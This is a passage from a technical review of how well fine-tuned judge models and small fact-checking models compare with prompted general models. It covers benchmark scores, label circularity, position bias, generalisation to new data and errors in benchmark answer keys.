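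Fable 5's lead over the other models is even less certain. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. The models averaged 52%, and their scores were about as spread out as random guesses would be. Fable 5's accuracy did rise from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, which is some independent evidence that it was doing better than guessing. The other models did not show the same steady improvement.

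Nine of the other models came out after Fable 5, in June and July 2026, and none beat it. They scored between 46% and 59%, with no sign that general progress was closing the gap. On 92 pairs, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score slightly below 50% does not show that a model's taste is opposite to the researchers'.

The models erred partly because they did not follow the rubric, which told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched the label on 31% of these pairs when the question was shown and 47% when it was hidden. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the models' explanations support the same conclusion. A classifier found that 42% of the verdicts on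 these pairs rested mainly on the question, compared with 5% on the others. General models can therefore fail to follow an instruction in the prompt even without narrow fine-tuning.

The labels are also hard to match. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 final labels. A model might judge proposals sensibly and still disagree with that person. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its researchers agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Still, experts who took no part in the researchers' discussions agreed with the labels far more often than chance, so the labels reflect a shared standard that most models failed to pick up.

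Models do much better at research tasks with measurable results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem and learned from the outcomes. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human experts with less than half the computing power. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, but the contrast fits the results on JudgeBench and MT-Bench, where newer models improved greatly on correctness but very little on preference.

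### When a general model supplies the labels

A specialised judge trained on a general model's labels, as Qwen3Guard was, inherits some of that model's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but a consistent preference for, say, confident-sounding text does not, so the fine-tuned judge can pick up that bias. A developer can discard labels that change when the order of the answers changes, though this removes many of the difficult cases from the training data.

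The problem is worse when the same model also labels the test. Suppose a general model is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and its labels serve as the answer key. A specialised judge that copies it perfectly scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. Suppose another judge is right on 96% of cases and makes its mistakes independently of the general model. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the better judge scores 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 87%, which is 13 points below the copy. Such a test also can't show that a specialised judge has surpassed the model that labelled its data.

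Labels that can be verified without a model's judgment avoid this circularity. The JudgeBench results are good evidence of real skill because a mathematical answer is correct or incorrect regardless of any model's output. The labels in *Tampered ML* are nearly as independent, because they depend on which text the researchers altered. However, models chose and checked the planted flaws, so Ebadian and colleagues had graduate-level reviewers examine a sample. An estimated 86% of the items were valid (interval 81% to 91%), so some of the apparent errors on that benchmark must be faults in the items.

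Human labels also avoid this circularity, but people disagree, and a model can influence which items they see. Opus 4.6 helped filter the proposals for TASTE before any researcher read them, and it later scored 45% as a judge. The filtering may have lowered that score by removing the proposals Opus considered weak, which would have made the rest harder for it to tell apart.

A developer who can't label everything by hand can still check the judge against a sample of human labels. If it agrees with careful human labels on 90% of 200 randomly chosen items, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a good judge from a poor one, but not to rank two judges that differ by a point or two.

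## Do judges fine-tuned to rate quality hold up outside their training data?

In 2023, several teams fine-tuned open models to judge chatbot answers in place of GPT-4, which researchers couldn't inspect and could use only by sending data to an outside company. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested four of these judges and concluded that fine-tuning had turned them into "task-specific" classifiers. The four, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, have 7 or 13 billion weights each. JudgeLM and PandaLM learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

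### New data and new formats

Huang and colleagues ran each judge on its own test, on the other judges' tests and on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels, except in the Prometheus column. Judges give scores on that test, so the column shows the correlation between their scores and the labels, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
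|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

On their own tests, the three judges that compare answers scored within 7 points of GPT-4, and Prometheus scored higher than GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which gives an advantage to a judge trained on thousands of similar GPT-4 labels.

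Fine-tuned judges did only moderately worse on new data in a familiar format. Auto-J did better on PandaLM's test than PandaLM itself, and JudgeLM nearly matched it. A new format did much more harm. Prometheus matched fewer than 30% of the labels when it had to choose between two answers. When it scored each answer separately and the scores were then compared, it matched 54.2% on JudgeLM's test and 45.3% on PandaLM's. Much of its apparent bad judgment therefore came from being specialised to one format, although it still did worse than GPT-3.5 on both tests.

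All four judges trailed GPT-4 by 12 to 18 points on MT-Bench. They did worst on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges picked the right answer in 17% to 47% of these misleading pairs, depending on the judge and the part, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the fine-tuned judges chose the better-looking wrong answer more often than not. Even on the ordinary pairs in the fifth part, the best fine-tuned judge scored 70%, while GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

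### Prompts that seemed to have no effect

Huang and colleagues tested Auto-J and Prometheus with prompts written for factuality or toxicity, and again with each judge's original, general prompt. In all eight comparisons, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.1 points lower with the specific prompt. They concluded that both judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

In the same table, however, a safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, from 71.8% to 86.9%, so this judge did use its prompt at least once. The researchers also didn't try the general prompt on GPT-4, so it is unclear how much a specific prompt should help on these tests.

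The fine-tuned judges showed clearer signs of lost flexibility when asked to reason first. JudgeLM and PandaLM normally give their verdict before any explanation. Both still did so when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and their accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on JudgeLM's test and 5.6 on PandaLM's, and GPT-4's by 1.3 on PandaLM's.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had more mixed effects. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's did not change. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, but GPT-3.5's rose. On JudgeLM's test, the examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. Since general models can also lose accuracy when examples are added, such a drop is not a sign of damage from fine-tuning.

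The researchers also retrained JudgeLM to write its reasoning before its scores. With the explanations from the original training data, accuracy on its own test barely changed, but accuracy on SALAD-Bench fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. With explanations written by o1-preview, a much stronger model, SALAD-Bench accuracy fell further, to 72.4%. This may be because o1-preview was told the score and asked to justify it, so JudgeLM learned to imitate justifications rather than work out a verdict.

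### Are these judges just classifiers?

To test that idea, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was the chatbot Vicuna-7B, trained to write its verdict, and the second was Vicuna with a classification head. The third was DeBERTa, also with a classification head, which is about 20 times smaller and can't write text. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. They were also close on the PandaLM and Prometheus tests. DeBERTa fell well behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the inputs were too long for it.

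The three models also gave similar verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, they agreed with one another at an F1 of 82.7 to 84.5, but with GPT-4 at only 64 to 65. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

These results show that the ability to write added almost nothing on familiar data. The three models agreed with one another more than with the test labels, against which their F1 was 68 to 72. They must therefore share many of their disagreements with the labels, perhaps because they learned the same shortcuts or because some labels are noise that no model could predict. But the results don't show that the generative judge had lost any ability, because two models that learn the same labels well will agree on similar inputs even if one can also do many other things.

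Huang and colleagues did not test untuned versions of the four judges, so their comparison with GPT-4 can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model size. An untuned Vicuna might prefer polished wrong answers too. PandaLM started from the original LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, so it may have had little instruction-following ability to lose. The study is good evidence that these four judges could not replace GPT-4, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

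### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

The shelf-life study by Singh and colleagues includes untuned models. It varies the questions separately from the pairs of responses being judged. This matters because a judge in use receives both new questions and answers from newer chatbots.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per question from each of nine models, mostly on olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Models in the weaker, mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of the problems on average, and those in the stronger, mostly newer group solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style.

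Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B were trained as judges on verdicts and explanations sampled from GPT-4o. Training used supervised fine-tuning on the correct judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both. DPO trains a model to make a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one. The main measure was consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, for which guessing scores 25%.

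If Acc_new(J_old) is the accuracy on newer answers of a judge trained on older ones, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the study's two main quantities are

FutureProof = Acc_new(J_old) − Acc_old(J_old)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_new(J_new) − Acc_new(J_old)

FutureProof compares one judge's performance on two sets of answers. RefreshAdvantage measures the gain from retraining by comparing two judges on the same newer answers. The table reports consistent accuracy for the combined recipe on questions that did not appear in training.

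| Model | Untuned, older answers | Untuned, newer answers | Trained on older, older answers | Trained on older, newer answers | Trained on newer, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

FutureProof was negative for every model and recipe, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise to stronger models' answers. But between older and newer answers, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across the nine combinations of model and recipe, and by 3.5 points for the untuned models, so most of the drop probably occurs because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. Judges trained only on older answers still beat their untuned versions on newer answers by 6 to 28 points.

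RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem because both judges rate the same pairs. It averaged 4.1 points on DeepScaleR and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro, so training on up-to-date answers helps. On older answers, the retrained DeepScaleR judges were only about one point worse on average. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers, which takes less compute, helped less. The researchers call it a good compromise, but their accuracy table shows almost no gain on newer answers for two of the three models.

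Training did make the judges less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. On DeepScaleR, the trained judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training set, compared with a difference of 0.3 points for the untuned models. The largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, was in Mistral-24B with the combined recipe. The judges had probably memorised some of the solutions, which would help them recognise correct answers to questions they had seen. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if all the answers are new.

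Every trained judge beat its untuned version on both newer answers and new questions, so fine-tuning did not erode the ability to judge in these tests. But the subject and the judging prompt stayed the same throughout, and Huang and colleagues' judges also did well under those conditions.

### Judges trained to reason before a verdict

Newer judges differ from the 2023 ones in how they are trained and in how varied their data are. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. To create pairs with a known better answer for open-ended requests, they had a model distort each user's request and answer the distorted version, then used that answer as the worse one. The rest of the 22,000 pairs came from mathematics problems. They rewarded the judge for correct verdicts, regardless of the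 reasoning behind them.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning. They found that imitation alone tends to make a judge overfit to patterns in the examples. Their judge starts by classifying each request as reasoning or conversation. It solves reasoning problems itself before checking the answers for errors, and for conversation it writes and weights its own grading criteria.

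*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FARE, which was trained on more varied data. The 2.5 million examples cover five tasks, including comparing answers, scoring one answer and finding the faulty step in a solution. The researchers wrote grading instructions for each source of data. During training, the model writes four judgments per example, and a program keeps one with the correct verdict, if there is one. The model trains on the judgments that were kept, then repeats the process with the next batch. *Retaining by Doing* found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own recent outputs, as FARE does, preserved other abilities better than ordinary supervised training.

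The table gives consistent accuracy on JudgeBench before and after training.

| Judge | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| J1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| FARE-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base after brief initial training | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| FARE-20B | gpt-oss-20b | 59.4 | 64.3 |

All four judges improved on a benchmark outside their training data. Part of the improvement comes from the training method. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, used the same starting models and the same pairs as J1 but was trained with DPO. Its 8B version scored 30.2%, slightly below the untuned model, and its 70B version scored 56.6%. Llama-70B fine-tuned on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, most of them presumably not about judging, scored 46.0%, below both EvalPlanner's 70B version and the untuned model.

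A comparison on short stories gave a similar result. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to predict which of two stories a larger judge preferred. The untuned model was right 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. Reasoning seems to help a judge much more when training rewards correct verdicts than when the judge only copies another model's reasoning, which helps explain why adding written explanations to JudgeLM's training data failed.

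The new judges also do better on some of the tasks for which the old ones were criticized. J1-70B scored 69.3% on FollowBenchEval, compared with 52.2% for its base model. This benchmark tests whether a judge can check detailed instructions such as a word limit, which is close to the skill that LLMBar found missing. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first error in a mathematical solution, FARE-20B scored 84.4, compared with 73.9 for its base model, gpt-oss-20b.

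Fine-tuned judges can still do poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data. The 14B and 32B versions of RM-R1, trained on conversation, code and mathematics, scored 19.9% and 23.9% on When2Call, a benchmark about AI agents' use of tools such as search engines. Guessing would score 25%. Without a score for RM-R1's own starting models, it is unclear whether its training caused the failure or merely didn't fix it. FARE-20B, whose training data included tool use, scored 76.7%, up from 61.3% for untuned gpt-oss-20b. But FARE's broader training didn't help everywhere, as the standard version of Qwen3-8B, with no training as a judge, beat FARE-8B by about a point on two of the five pairwise benchmarks.

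### How they compare with prompted models

Prompted general models score well above fine-tuned judges on JudgeBench. In Xu and colleagues' tests, untuned gpt-oss-120b scored 70.3%, six points more than FARE-20B, and GPT-5 scored 84.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues measured 68.9% for DeepSeek-R1, nine points more than J1-70B. Models from 2026 have widened the gap. Norman and colleagues report that 96.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual verdicts were correct. If that accuracy holds across both orders of presenting the answers, the model judged at least 92.8% of pairs correctly in both orders.

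Specialised judges have improved too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a JudgeBench score of 88.3% for a judge trained to help develop a model for Indian languages. The score fell to 83.7% when judgments were limited to 4,096 tokens, because some ended before the verdict. JudgeBench scores depend heavily on whether a judge must be right with the two responses shown in both orders, so this score may not be comparable with FARE's.

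Fine-tuned judges and general-purpose models score nearly the same on the original RewardBench. J1-70B scored 93.3%, although its developers had used this benchmark to choose between versions of their model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher in Norman and colleagues' tests. These scores are so high that the benchmark can no longer separate good judges. RewardBench 2, its harder successor, would be a better test, but the main evaluations of J1, RM-R1 and FARE don't include it.

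RewardBench also includes questions of preference, where model size matters less. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, J1-70B scored 66.3%, its untuned base model 65.9% and DeepSeek-R1 68.0%. Training therefore added only 0.4 points on this set, compared with 7 on questions with a correct answer. Newer prompted models show the same pattern on JudgeBench and MT-Bench.

### When one kind of judging displaces another

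A judge model can get worse at one kind of judging while it learns another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7B reasoning model to judge mathematics, then added code and finally safety. They measured its accuracy on the matching parts of RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
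| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Learning to judge mathematics improved the model's judgment of code, but made it 3 points worse at judging safety. Su and colleagues explain such losses with an approximation for how one training step changes the loss on domain e:

ΔL_e ≈ −η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d)]

The sum runs over the other domains d. Each g is the gradient of the loss on one domain, λ is that domain's weight in the mixture, and η is the learning rate. The first term always lowers the loss on e. Each dot product is positive if the two domains' gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing ones. If safety has no weight in the mixture, the first term is zero and cannot offset a negative dot product.

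One remedy is to train a separate judge for each domain and then combine them in a fresh copy of the base model. The copy writes judgments, and the specialist for that domain scores each token by whether it would have given that token a higher or lower probability. Across eight benchmarks, the combined judge scored about 5% higher, in relative terms, than a judge trained by reinforcement learning on the mixed data.

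The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on model size. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges before and after fine-tuning on multilingual feedback data. The smaller models improved both in-domain and on FLASK, an out-of-domain benchmark. The 70B models improved in-domain but got worse on FLASK. Lobo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the smallest model harmed most. A small untuned model may be such a poor judge that almost any training helps, while a large one already has a general skill that narrow training can damage. If so, there is less reason to fine-tune a judge when the base model is strong.

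### Bias after training

Developers often fine-tune judges to reduce the biases of prompted ones, and training makes verdicts more stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared M-Prometheus-3B, a fine-tuned judge, with its base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On a measure of how unstable a model's preferences are within pairs, the base model scored 0.530 and the fine-tuned judge 0.245. The fine-tuned judge was therefore more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

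Fine-tuning reduces position bias but doesn't eliminate it. Swapping the order of the two answers changed untuned Llama-3.1-8B's verdict on 37.4% of JudgeBench pairs. J1-8B, which saw every training pair in both orders, changed its verdict on 27.7%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced this slightly, to 26.0%. J1-70B still changed its verdict on 20.6% of pairs.

Training can also reverse a judge's position bias. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs with the responses in one order and 42.3% with them swapped. EvalPlanner-8B, which was trained from it, scored 38.2% and 62.8% in the same two orders. Applying a correction for the base model's bias to the fine-tuned judge would have made that judge worse.

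Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges to score each answer separately, so that the order of the answers couldn't affect the result. The 8B version reached 57.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0% for the 8B version that compares answers. Much of that gain comes from how accuracy is measured, because a judge that guesses has to pick the better answer in both orders to get a comparison right, but has to give it the higher score only once when scoring separately. At 70B, both versions reached 60.0%, and the one that scores separately gave both answers the same score on 16.6% of pairs.

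Fine-tuning can also make scores more extreme. In the multilingual study, judges fine-tuned with English instructions gave more 1s and 5s on FLASK and fewer scores in between. This could matter to an operator who uses a threshold, because moving it would affect fewer items.

### When a model trains against the judge

Developers also use judges to train other models, which tests the judges harder than a benchmark does. As the model in training learns to give answers the judge rates highly, its answers move steadily away from the judge's training data.

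Raychev and colleagues studied this with short stories. A model wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Some of the judges were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before choosing, while others were trained with supervised fine-tuning and gave only a verdict. A separate 32B judge, trained on Reddit votes, compared the resulting stories and rated each version of the model using Elo, the system used to rank chess players.

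The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a judge that gave only a verdict was better. With 4B models, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached by a writer trained with an untuned reasoning judge. Some reasoning judges were more useful at an earlier point in their training, before they reached their highest accuracy.

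The 32B reference judge may have been biased toward one side, since it also gives only a verdict and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The comparison changes both the training method and the format, so it doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the decline. The late crossover is harder to dismiss, because both of those judges reasoned before judging. Fine-tuning had made one of them far more accurate on human-written stories, but by the end of the run that judge had produced the worse writer.

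## Can small fact-checking models replace prompted general models?

Fact-checking can mean two different tasks. Suppose the chatbot gives the nurse a figure for a dangerous daily dose of paracetamol. A checker could compare the figure with a leaflet that the operator supplies, or it could try to establish whether the figure is true. If the chatbot repeats a misprint from the leaflet, the claim passes the first check even though it is false. A correct figure fails that check if the leaflet doesn't mention it.

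The first task is to check whether a supplied text logically supports a statement. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the widely used LLM-AggreFact benchmark, calls this grounded factuality. The input contains everything the checker needs, so a small model can do well if it reads carefully. The second task requires knowledge, and small models store less of it, as the two gpt-oss models' SimpleQA scores showed. Google DeepMind (2025) also separates these abilities, with different benchmarks for internal knowledge, use of search and grounding in a supplied text.

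Large models also struggle with the second task when they have nothing to check against. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 mini and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The models had to spot hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 200 chatbot responses without any reference text. They matched 54% to 56% of the human labels, where guessing would match 50%, yet their average stated confidence was over 90%. On 400 summaries with their source documents, all three matched 69% to 70% of the labels. The two sets differ in content and labelling, so the missing documents may not explain the whole gap.

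Search can supply the missing evidence, but it also introduces errors. *R2VC* (2026) classifies the failures of a system that retrieves its own evidence. The system's retrieval failures mostly involve passages about a different entity with a similar name, so a checker can read the passage correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

### From a response to a verdict

A grounded checker first splits a response into claims, usually one per sentence, and pairs each claim with one or more passages. A model labels each pair as supported or unsupported, and a program combines the labels. In the set-up of *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, a claim c counts as supported if at least one document D_j supports it:

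verdict(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

Here M is the model's label, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. An operator could accept a response only if every claim in it passes, but false alarms add up under this rule. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent, a fully supported ten-sentence response passes only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Flagging individual sentences for review avoids discarding the whole response.

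One of Tang and colleagues' examples shows why the labelling step is difficult. The document is an interview in which the host, Lin, mentions that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control. The guest, Trippler, replies that these things are within their control, then adds "Weather, I understand" and tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. The claim to check is that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, but experts disagree.

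The claim contains four facts. Lin's remark supports the two about what airlines argue, and Trippler's reply supports the third, that experts disagree about labour. The fourth, that experts disagree about weather, is unsupported, which makes the whole claim unsupported. Trippler's first sentence seems to support the fourth fact, but the short concession that follows reverses this. A checker that matches words or stops at the first relevant sentence would wrongly mark the fourth fact as supported.

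Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting every sentence into such facts and checking them separately. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and their best model's fell by 1.4, while splitting required two to four times as many checks. They instead trained their model to check all the facts in a sentence at once.

### How synthetic data trained MiniCheck

Human-labeled datasets of real hallucinations are small and mostly reserved for testing, so Tang and colleagues generated training data. In the first of their two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentence pairs. The document and the claim form a training example labeled as supported.

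To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again without one sentence of a pair. The pipeline keeps this version only if GPT-4 finds that the remaining information no longer implies the fact. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, so the model can't learn to recognise unsupported claims by their wording alone. Lenin and colleagues' repair of HaloGuard 2.0 relied on a similar principle. The second method makes the documents more realistic by starting from human-written ones and removing sentences.

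The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large, which has 770 million weights, on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an existing dataset on whether one text implies another. They then tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which at the time combined ten human-labeled datasets. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

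MiniCheck averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Checking the test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. People labelled the test claims, so MiniCheck could not score well merely by copying GPT-4.

The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The same Flan-T5 model fine-tuned on all 163,000 ANLI examples scored only 61.4%. AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%.

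### The leaderboard in 2026

A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, later took first place on the leaderboard, ahead of prompted models many times its size. The table combines scores from *HalluGuard* (2025), which introduces a rival checker, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which took its scores from the leaderboard in November 2026. LLM-AggreFact has gained an eleventh dataset since the 2024 averages were computed, so the averages in the table are not comparable with them.

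| System | Type | Weights | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | Not given | 78.7 |
| nimble-v4 | Decision model | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 32 billion | 77.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Fact-checker | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | Not given | 77.2 |
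| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Guard model | 8 billion | 76.5 |

Decision models now hold the top five places. Cloudflare's *Changelog* explains that they read a text and a set of questions and return a probability for every allowed answer. OpenRouter lists Clef, Cloudflare's own decision model, as a fine-tuned version of the general model Qwen3.8-27B. These models output only labels and scores, but the user writes the question, so their training covers a broad range of subjects in a narrow format. In this they resemble gpt-oss-safeguard more than MiniCheck, and at 27 billion weights they are not especially small.

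The scores are very close. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, measured 79.5% for their own system, which combines two decision models with a general one. The 95% interval for that score runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The test labels are public, and any of these models may have seen them in training.

Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, comes within about a point of two untuned general models. Evidence on two other detectors, HHEM and Lynx, is harder to interpret. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compares both with a prompted judge on six applications that answer questions from retrieved documents. However, Sardana counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the results mix hallucination detection with the detection of other errors. The code is also in a repository owned by Cleanlab, which makes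 another detector in the comparison.

Vectara, which makes HHEM, has used it since 2023 to rank general models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether newer models add more unsupported material or HHEM misjudges the way they write. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge limitations in current detectors. In response, they developed FaithJudge at Vectara by prompting a general model with examples that people have labelled. Vectara has little commercial reason to prefer a prompted judge to its own specialised detector, so this counts for more than most vendors' evidence.

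### Similar scores, different mistakes

The general models in the table are not the latest. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, although Astra cost 187 times as much. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Their balanced accuracy was still similar because Astra rejected more of the supported claims.

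Astra did little reasoning in this test. The prompt forbade written reasoning, and at the main setting the model used no hidden reasoning tokens on 407 of the 495 claims. Raising the reasoning effort changed the score by only 0.3 points, but the median response still used 21 reasoning tokens. Astra might score higher if it reasoned through each claim.

Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern on 2,992 claims. A prompted frontier model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and accepted 79.7% of supported ones. Two decision models each caught about 67% and accepted about 89%. All three had balanced accuracies between 77.8% and 79.6%. Changing a decision model's threshold would let it catch more unsupported claims but accept fewer supported ones, or the reverse.

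The tendency towards acceptance doesn't appear in every test. On 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, Li and colleagues found that Jev caught about as many hallucinated answers as GPT-6 (80.1% against 79.6%) but wrongly rejected more correct ones (5.6% against 2.9%). Operators therefore have to measure both kinds of error on material like their own.

### Errors in the answer key

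Many of the labels behind these scores are wrong or debatable. Some earlier researchers, including Godbole and Jia in *Verify with Caution* (2025), assumed the labels were accurate. Seo, Han and colleagues tested this assumption in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), using 1,749 examples from the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. They had four general models check each example, then picked out the 344 cases where a model's answer differed from the human label and three model judges approved of the model's reasoning. Two researchers examined each of these cases and found 117 mislabelled examples and 159 ambiguous ones, together about 16% of the 1,749 examples.

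Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Before the changes, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked second of nine models with 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. Afterwards it ranked fifth with 81.2, and o1 scored 85.4.

The size of this reversal is less certain than the existence of label errors. The researchers reviewed an example only if a general model's answer differed from its label, so a wrong label would have stayed in the test if only MiniCheck's answer differed from it. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but other general models probably give many of the same answers. People made the final decisions, though, and agreed with the original label in 68 of the 344 cases.

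Bad labels may also explain why some scores hardly move, since a checker loses points when it correctly accepts a claim wrongly labeled "unsupported". On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six leading systems in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. In Seo and colleagues' sample, the number of ExpertQA claims labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 after the review. For AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, it fell from 47 to 21.

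HaluEval also contains wrong labels. Li and colleagues had a person review answers that Jev or GPT-6 had apparently misjudged. Of 26 answers where both models disagreed with the label, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support. On a sample of 240 answers with corrected labels, Jev scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%.

### Several steps, long documents and unfamiliar errors

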